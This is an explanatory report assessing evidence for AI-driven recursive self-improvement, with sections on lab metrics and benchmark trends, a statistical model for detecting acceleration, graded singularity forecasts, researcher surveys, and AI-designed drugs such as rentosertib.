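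Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight. Like the critics of Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", he warns that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point. Measuring the pace of AI progress is the way to avoid this illusion.

### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Clark adds that Anthropic's researchers each produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Anthropic also has an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work autonomously and people supervise only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August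 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings for the index.

Anthropic's results on individual tasks are more striking. In one test, a model has to make the training program of a small language model run as fast as possible on ordinary processors. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and a model from April 2026 made it 52 times as fast on average. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for which Anthropic had measured the gap between a weak baseline and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of the gap, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

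People had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the first test also has a clear goal and an automatic score. Judgement about what to work on is harder to test. The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, a Russian report on an essay Anthropic published in June, puts Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the essay, Anthropic still named weak performance on abstract requests as the main barrier between current AI and a system that could build its own successor. The company added that recursive self-improvement had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

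OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reports that, in OpenAI's measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. Li and colleagues caution that this figure measures running time, not useful research labour, and that OpenAI's computing power was growing too.

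Companies have also been releasing models more often. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model and 73 to the one after. In 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. But companies decide what to call a new model, and they can split one large improvement into several releases.

All of these companies measured themselves and have an interest in the result. In October Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the core of its business plan. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

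### Why a high level of automation is not acceleration

Suppose AI takes over enough of a company's research to double its speed, and the speed then stays constant. The company makes two years' worth of progress every calendar year, but its second year is no faster than its first. In an intelligence explosion, the progress itself would have to keep increasing the speed, from two to four to eight times the original.

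The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to that multiplier. If Anthropic's index measured research by the time it used to take, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true figure may be higher, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, because Claude's share takes time too. The index also cannot exceed 100%, so it could show when automation was complete, which is when an explosion ought to begin, but it would not rise any further.

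Klainerman makes a related distinction between improving components under human direction and starting a process that sustains itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around its own coding agent and keeps the changes that raise its test scores. Klainerman accepts that both systems really do improve part of themselves. He compares the remaining step, starting a self-sustaining process, to the origin of life, since chemists have made many of a cell's ingredients but still cannot assemble a living cell.

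The comparison with a cell is too strict in one respect. A cell has to sustain itself without help from chemists, whereas an AI company can keep a few people involved for as long as they are useful. The test is whether each improvement brings the next one sooner, and Tadepalli's model showed that this does not require full autonomy.

### Has the pace changed?

The most widely cited evidence that AI progress is speeding up is METR's measure of the length of task a system can complete half the time. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, doubling about every three months. In its January 2026 report, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

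The doubling time shortened once, around 2024. An explosion would require it to keep shortening, and METR can no longer measure whether it has. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long, and it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, considers 100 hours plausible by the end of 2026. Going from twelve hours to 100 takes about three doublings, so even if she is right, the trend will only have continued at nearly its existing speed.

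The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling so far, because Epoch AI adds harder tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

The index began rising faster in 2024, but at the beginning of 2025 AI systems were still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. That share then rose above 80%, while the index kept climbing at almost the same rate. If automation were already driving an explosion, the index should have climbed faster as the share rose. A better explanation for the change in 2024 is that developers began training models to reason step by step, an idea that came from human researchers.

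A constant slope could hide a growing contribution from AI, because new ideas get harder to find and progress might have slowed in 2026 without AI's help. The index is also a constructed scale, and nobody knows whether gaining a point at 165 takes as much research as gaining one at 145. One or two years of data, with only a few record-setting models, would not reveal a modest change in slope.

Rapid growth in computing power is another complication, because faster progress at Anthropic could come from the extra chips, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it to credit to Claude. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the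 year to September 2027. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

Mohamed El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that rising costs refute the whole idea. If AI were improving itself, he reasoned, each advance should need less human effort and money, but spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is a bad measure of this because scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were already close to that. Companies may also be spending more because each dollar achieves more. His observation that sustained, autonomous self-improvement had never occurred was fair in November 2025, but his claim that experiments in self-improvement always level off after a cycle or two is less convincing now that AI does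 much more of the research.

### Evidence that the feedback is still weak

Anthropic, which has data that outsiders lack, has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Its amended prospectus is consistent with that. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company has not identified any current model as having crossed its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", though it is still evaluating the data and says future models may soon cross it. A prospectus is a better source for this than a speech, because investors misled by a prospectus can sue. The threat of lawsuits also gives the company's lawyers a reason to list every conceivable risk, so the warning about future models is weaker evidence than the statement about current ones.

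Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar verdict by a different method. They estimate 9%, while self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%. At 9%, the loop only amplifies growth that comes from outside it. If a company doubles its computing power, AI helps it get more out of the new chips, but progress slows once it stops adding chips. The estimate is rough, and one or two generations of better agents could close the gap. Chan and colleagues, who cite this work, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

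Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models' scores on many other tests had risen sharply. This gap would be expected if training improves a model most on work that a program can score, because real research tasks also involve choices that no program can score.

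Kirgis and colleagues studied that mixture directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents failed where Anthropic's own essay had located the main barrier.

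AI systems have, however, occasionally carried out the whole research process. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept less finished work than the main conference does, so this result shows that AI can complete the process, but not that the process produces the discoveries that make the next model better.

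### How early an observer could detect an explosion

Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus that it has not always recognized immediately when the development of its models sped up, and that it might fail to do so again. Li and colleagues calculated how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. In their version of the feedback model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each one shortens the average wait for the next. An observer has to distinguish this from steady exponential growth, in which the average wait stays the same.

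They assume an ideal observer who sees each improvement as it arrives, knows how often improvements came at the start, and knows exactly how much each would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. After n improvements, the observer decides once whether an explosion is under way. The chances of a false alarm and of missing a real explosion must each be no higher than a chosen level, such as 5%.

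If each improvement raises software quality by a fraction h, it raises the rate at which improvements arrive by a small step ℓ on a logarithmic scale:

ℓ = (λ − β) · log(1 + h)

Chan and colleagues use exponents for which λ − β is 0.39. For improvements of 10%, ℓ is then 0.39 × 0.0953, or about 0.0372, so each improvement makes the following ones arrive about 3.8% faster.

A difference of 3.8% is invisible in a single wait, because random waits of this kind typically vary by as much as their average length. But the differences build up. After k improvements the logarithm of the rate has moved by kℓ, and the evidence that one wait provides grows with the square of that, k²ℓ². Summed over n waits, this comes to about n³ℓ²/3, so a record twice as long contains roughly eight times as much evidence. For small ℓ, the two errors fall to the chosen level when:

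n^(3/2) · ℓ / √12 = z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the error level, 1.645 for 5%. Solving for n gives:

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

For 10% improvements, the first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.97, so n is 28.6. The observer therefore needs 29 improvements, which multiply software quality by 1.1²⁹, or about 16. The formula is approximate, and the exact minimum is 30 improvements, which multiply quality by about 17. By then, improvements arrive three times as often as at the start.

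The table gives the exact results for improvements of different sizes, with software quality initially growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The last column is the average time left until the model's blow-up.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in software quality by then | Months elapsed (average) | Months left (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
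| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Many small improvements give an earlier warning than a few large ones, because an observer can measure more of the waits between improvements before much has changed. If progress came in doublings, the observer could decide whether it was speeding up only after research had become about ten times as fast. The number of months this takes depends on the assumed starting pace, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement is.

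A real observer would find acceleration harder to detect from the same kind of record. If the starting rate is unknown, the number of improvements needed is expected to rise by a factor of about 1.59, though this has not been proved. For improvements of 10% each, that means 46 instead of 29, and roughly eightyfold growth in total. If the strength of the feedback is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because a sufficiently weak explosion can look like steady growth for an arbitrarily long time. The test also assumes that the acceleration began when the record did, whereas in practice the observer would have to find an unknown starting point in the middle of ordinary progress.

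Even counting improvements is difficult. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had produced. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and deciding how many are separate advances takes judgement. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. In AI research, a promising change may turn out months later not to work in a larger model.

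An observer inside a company could use more evidence than arrival times. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies report to governments and outside auditors what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The budget figures would help to separate the effect of AI labour from that of extra chips, which the public indices cannot do. Some companies voluntarily publish a few of these indicators, but each chooses its own, so nobody can yet compare the pace across companies.

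## How dated predictions of the singularity have turned out

Records of AI's current pace cover only a year or two, but people have been predicting dates for the arrival of superintelligent machines since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Ray Kurzweil also published hundreds of dated predictions about everyday technology, and volunteers have graded many of them.

### Dates that have passed and dates still open

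Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion calculations a second, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Ten years later he raised the estimate tenfold and expected machines with human-level intelligence by 2040.

Heads of AI companies have since predicted nearer dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

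| Forecaster | Prediction | For when | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1966) | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | Before 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec (1988) | A supercomputer with the power of a brain, by his estimate | Before 2010 | Met early, without human-level intelligence |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years; a surprise before 2005 or after 2030 | Thirty years have passed; the outer date is open |
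| Moravec (1998) | Human-level machines | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Musk (2024) | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed, if it must match people at everything |
| Amodei (2025) | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open for another year |

The only forecast in the table that has clearly come true is about hardware. In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator passed the 10 trillion calculations a second that Moravec had forecast, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. The failed forecasts are less damaging than they look because Good and Vinge both hedged, and forecasters who call something more likely than not should expect to be wrong fairly often.

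Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029, so the sceptics' joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away is unfair to him.

### Grading Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called the other 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years and had made his predictions by decade, not by year. Adding these 12 to the 115 gives the 86% accuracy that his admirers often quote.

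Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted someone other than Ray Kurzweil to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who rated statements as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer rated all 172. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for volunteer work.

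In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. He split them into 105 statements and asked volunteers to judge them against the world in 2019, before the pandemic. The 34 volunteers returned 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* gives the percentages.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
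|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | – | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Armstrong thought the 2009 results were respectable for ten-year forecasts and far better than chance. But nobody can calculate what chance would produce, because a forecaster can choose between bold predictions and safe ones. The 2019 prediction that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

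A more impressive success was Kurzweil's prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption, but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record almost everything a person did. He made this prediction years before smartphones and social networks became common. Its average rating was 1.4 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false).

His clearest misses involved virtual reality. For 2019 he predicted that an "all-enveloping tactile environment", meaning simulated touch over the whole body, would be widely available and fully convincing. Every volunteer who rated this statement called it false. The volunteers were unanimous about five statements in all, and they rated all five false.

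Many of the disputes arise from wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". When a critic marked this false, Kurzweil replied that people carried computers in their shirt pockets, wore iPods as pins and had computers in their hearing aids. He also argued that "personal computer" should mean any computer that serves one person, whatever it is sold as. That reading is reasonable, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. A grader could call the prediction weakly true by focusing on how small and portable computers had become, or false by focusing on clothing.

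Kurzweil's score also depends heavily on how graders divide the book into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong's 172 statements include one that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scores 50% on roads, although the only interesting part of the forecast failed. Splitting can also lower his score, since several statements may depend on one technology that never arrived.

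Most of the volunteers came from online communities with a strong interest in AI and forecasting, and some may not have known about products that were already on sale. Different people graded the two decades, so part of the fall from 42% to 24% may reflect stricter graders. But lenient reading alone hardly explains why Kurzweil gave himself 86% when the volunteers gave him 42% or less. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged his predictions surprisingly good but his assessment of them very inaccurate. That inaccuracy matters for his 2029 prediction, because a forecaster who grades himself this generously may also announce human-level AI before most other people would recognize it.

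### What AI researchers think of the argument

Kurzweil's score covers one person's predictions. Surveys measure what a much larger group thinks of the intelligence-explosion argument, but nobody can yet check whether those opinions are right.

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%, and published the results in 2017. One question presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought it likely or quite likely that this argument was "broadly correct", 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

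AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the question with a larger sample drawn from six publication venues. Of the 2,778 respondents (a 15% response rate), 299 received this question. Again 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely, while 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. With 299 answers, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points, so opinion had not measurably changed in seven years.

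Those years included the release of ChatGPT, and the same surveys show that researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in the newest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, so researchers were not simply predicting the same wait each time. Between 2016 and 2023, at least, they came to expect capable machines sooner without becoming more convinced that those machines would cause an intelligence explosion.

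Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked other respondents to assume that machines could already do every task better than people, and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A typical respondent therefore expected a dramatic speed-up within thirty years, but not the abrupt one that most accounts of the singularity describe.

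Low response rates are a reason for caution. For the newest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses. About 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for the sample. In the 2023 survey, authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but their views about extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's, which makes it less likely that the missing senior researchers would have changed the results much.

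Inconsistent answers are a more serious problem. In the newest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording.

Recent evidence on recursive self-improvement is more limited. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and AI companies, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible and when it might come. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% thought AI could already speed up its own development, another 21.4% expected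 this within two years, and only 2.9% said it would never happen. Respondents could believe that AI speeds up its own development and still doubt an explosion, since any useful coding assistant speeds up AI development a little.

A well-known 2012 study by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both researchers agreed with her. The correction removes one reason for ignoring expert opinion, but it does not show that experts' forecasts are accurate.

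### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have sometimes been right too. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were badly overestimating how far their early successes would take them, and decades of slow progress followed. The 2014 review by Armstrong and colleagues credits him with foresight.

Other sceptical forecasts have failed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. He expected a program that good to have general intelligence, and perhaps to prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Kurzweil had predicted in the 1980s that a computer would do so by 1998.

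Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-term questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts also assume fairly slow progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The expert figure implies that task length doubles about every seven months. METR's measurements for 50% reliability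 had shown it doubling about every three months since 2024, so the experts were in effect predicting that progress would slow sharply. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors concern tests with clear scores, which AI companies can train their models to pass. AI systems solved olympiad problems earlier than expected, which is evidence against slow forecasts of AI capability but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion.

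For decades Hofstadter thought human-level AI was very remote, and he was scathing about Kurzweil's predictions. In a 2023 interview he said that the progress of language models had undermined his core beliefs about the mind, and that he now feared AI would soon far surpass humans. His reversal carries some weight because he had spent his career studying how people think and had nothing obvious to gain from changing his mind. But he was reacting to how well the systems used language, and he offered no new evidence that they could improve themselves.

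The two sides are hard to compare fairly until all the deadlines have passed. If an optimist predicts that something will happen by 2050 and a sceptic predicts that it won't, only the optimist can be proved right before 2050. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic, has dealt with this by making many separate predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He has graded them publicly every year since *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Paul Allen's expectation that people would still be wondering about the singularity in 2100 offers no such early tests.

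### From gadgets to the singularity

Kurzweil's admirers use his record to support his larger claims. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, praising Kurzweil's "stunning 86% accuracy rate". Even if that figure were right, it would mostly measure how well he forecast consumer technology ten years ahead.

Such forecasts extend existing trends, with engineers and customers behaving much as before. An intelligence explosion would change who does the research, so success at extending the old trends is weak evidence about what would follow. What would follow depends on the returns to research effort and on bottlenecks, and forecasts about wearable computers or encrypted messages don't test those. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about transformative AI come largely from assumptions about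 history, such as which time frame to use and what path technology follows over the long term. Two forecasters could agree on every gadget for the next ten years and still disagree about those assumptions.

A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true in many places in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology had been available for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

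Kurzweil's dates have tended to be too early, and readers of Armstrong's gradings suggested two ways of correcting them. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI comes in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from the publication of the books in which he gave the original dates, they come in 2059 and 2085. However, one reader thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation arrived a few years late, while nanotube chips did not arrive. If that pattern holds, a correction based on all his predictions would date human-level AI too late and could still date the medical advances he promised too early.

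In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges would be unable to tell it from a person in conversation. The two men agreed on detailed rules in advance, including three judges and two-hour interviews, so the result should be hard to reinterpret afterwards. A win for Kurzweil would confirm his most famous date for AI, but the test covers only conversation, and a machine could pass it without being able to design a better machine.

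## Curing disease and ending ageing

Proponents of the singularity promise that AI will cure most or all diseases within about a decade, and that people will then stop dying of old age. These are some of their boldest promises, and one reader of Armstrong's gradings thought Kurzweil's predictions had been less accurate in biology than in software. AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development, which gives the first promise some support. The second has much less support, because nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people.

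### The promises and their conditions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defined as a system that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. After that, he expected medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150.

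Amodei rejects the idea that a superintelligence would solve everything within days, because cells and animals take time to grow and experiments often have to be done in sequence. He argues for a tenfold speed-up on the grounds that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits progress. He adds that scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes.

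The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because part of the delay was laboratory work. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't show experimentally that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Amodei's figure for cancer also goes beyond the trend he cites, a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. At that rate, a century of progress would cut death rates by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

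Demis Hassabis told CBS News in 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said designing a drug takes ten years on average, and AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. He was more cautious in his own post about the interview, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, where he wrote that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease". Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off that designs drugs with AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing and that the company hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year.

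Kurzweil promises the most. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (2024), an extract from his latest book, he wrote that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030, after which their remaining life expectancy would rise by more than a year for every year that passed. He expected AI-designed drugs to keep them alive until the 2030s, when tiny robots in the bloodstream would largely overcome disease and ageing. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) gave his date for escape velocity as 2032.

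### From target to approval

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists design molecules that act on the target and test them in cells and animals until one is good enough to nominate as a preclinical candidate. After further safety tests in animals, the candidate goes through three phases of trials in people, and a regulator then decides whether to approve it.

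The table combines typical figures for each step. Those for the three phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Step | Typical length | Share that move on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years | – | Down to 12–18 months, according to developers |
| Safety tests in animals | 1–2 years | – | Little |
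| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Possibly fewer failures |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear change |
| Phase 3: comparison with a placebo or another drug, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | No clear change |
| Review by the regulator | 6–12 months | – | Little |

Multiplying the three percentages shows that only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. A review by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, which is better than usual. In phase 2, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise to about 8%. AI seems to help chemists make molecules that the body tolerates,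 but there is no sign yet that it is better at choosing targets that matter in human disease.

The low success rate of drug trials is a serious obstacle to curing all disease within a decade. There are roughly 7,000 rare diseases, and most have no approved treatment. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. Developing one new drug for each rare disease within ten years would require 700 approvals a year. At a 6% success rate, more than 100,000 candidates would have to enter phase 1 over the decade. Some treatments would work for several diseases, but AI would still have to make trials far more successful, as well as speeding up molecule design.

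### Rentosertib

The best human evidence for an AI-designed drug comes from rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. The disease affects about five million people, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but usually don't stop it. The developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, by the company's researchers, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target to preclinical candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that this figure and the reported cost of about $150,000 come from the industry itself.

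The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. Buntz (2025) reports in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients.

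With about 18 patients in each group, these averages are very imprecise. The trial report in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo, so the two overlap. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% on the placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, an older drug for the disease. AJMC reports that patients on the highest dose had less trouble with coughing by their own account, but the other quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive. These results justify a larger trial but are too limited to establish that rentosertib works.

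Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in the larger, phase 3 trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the company plans to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

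Insilico nominated rentosertib in early 2021, so work on the target must have started around 2019. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, it will have taken about eleven years, slightly longer than the ten Hassabis gives for an ordinary drug. Part of that time went on raising money and organizing trials, which might go faster for later drugs. But even if the design had taken no time, patients would get the drug only a year and a half sooner.

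### Other AI drugs

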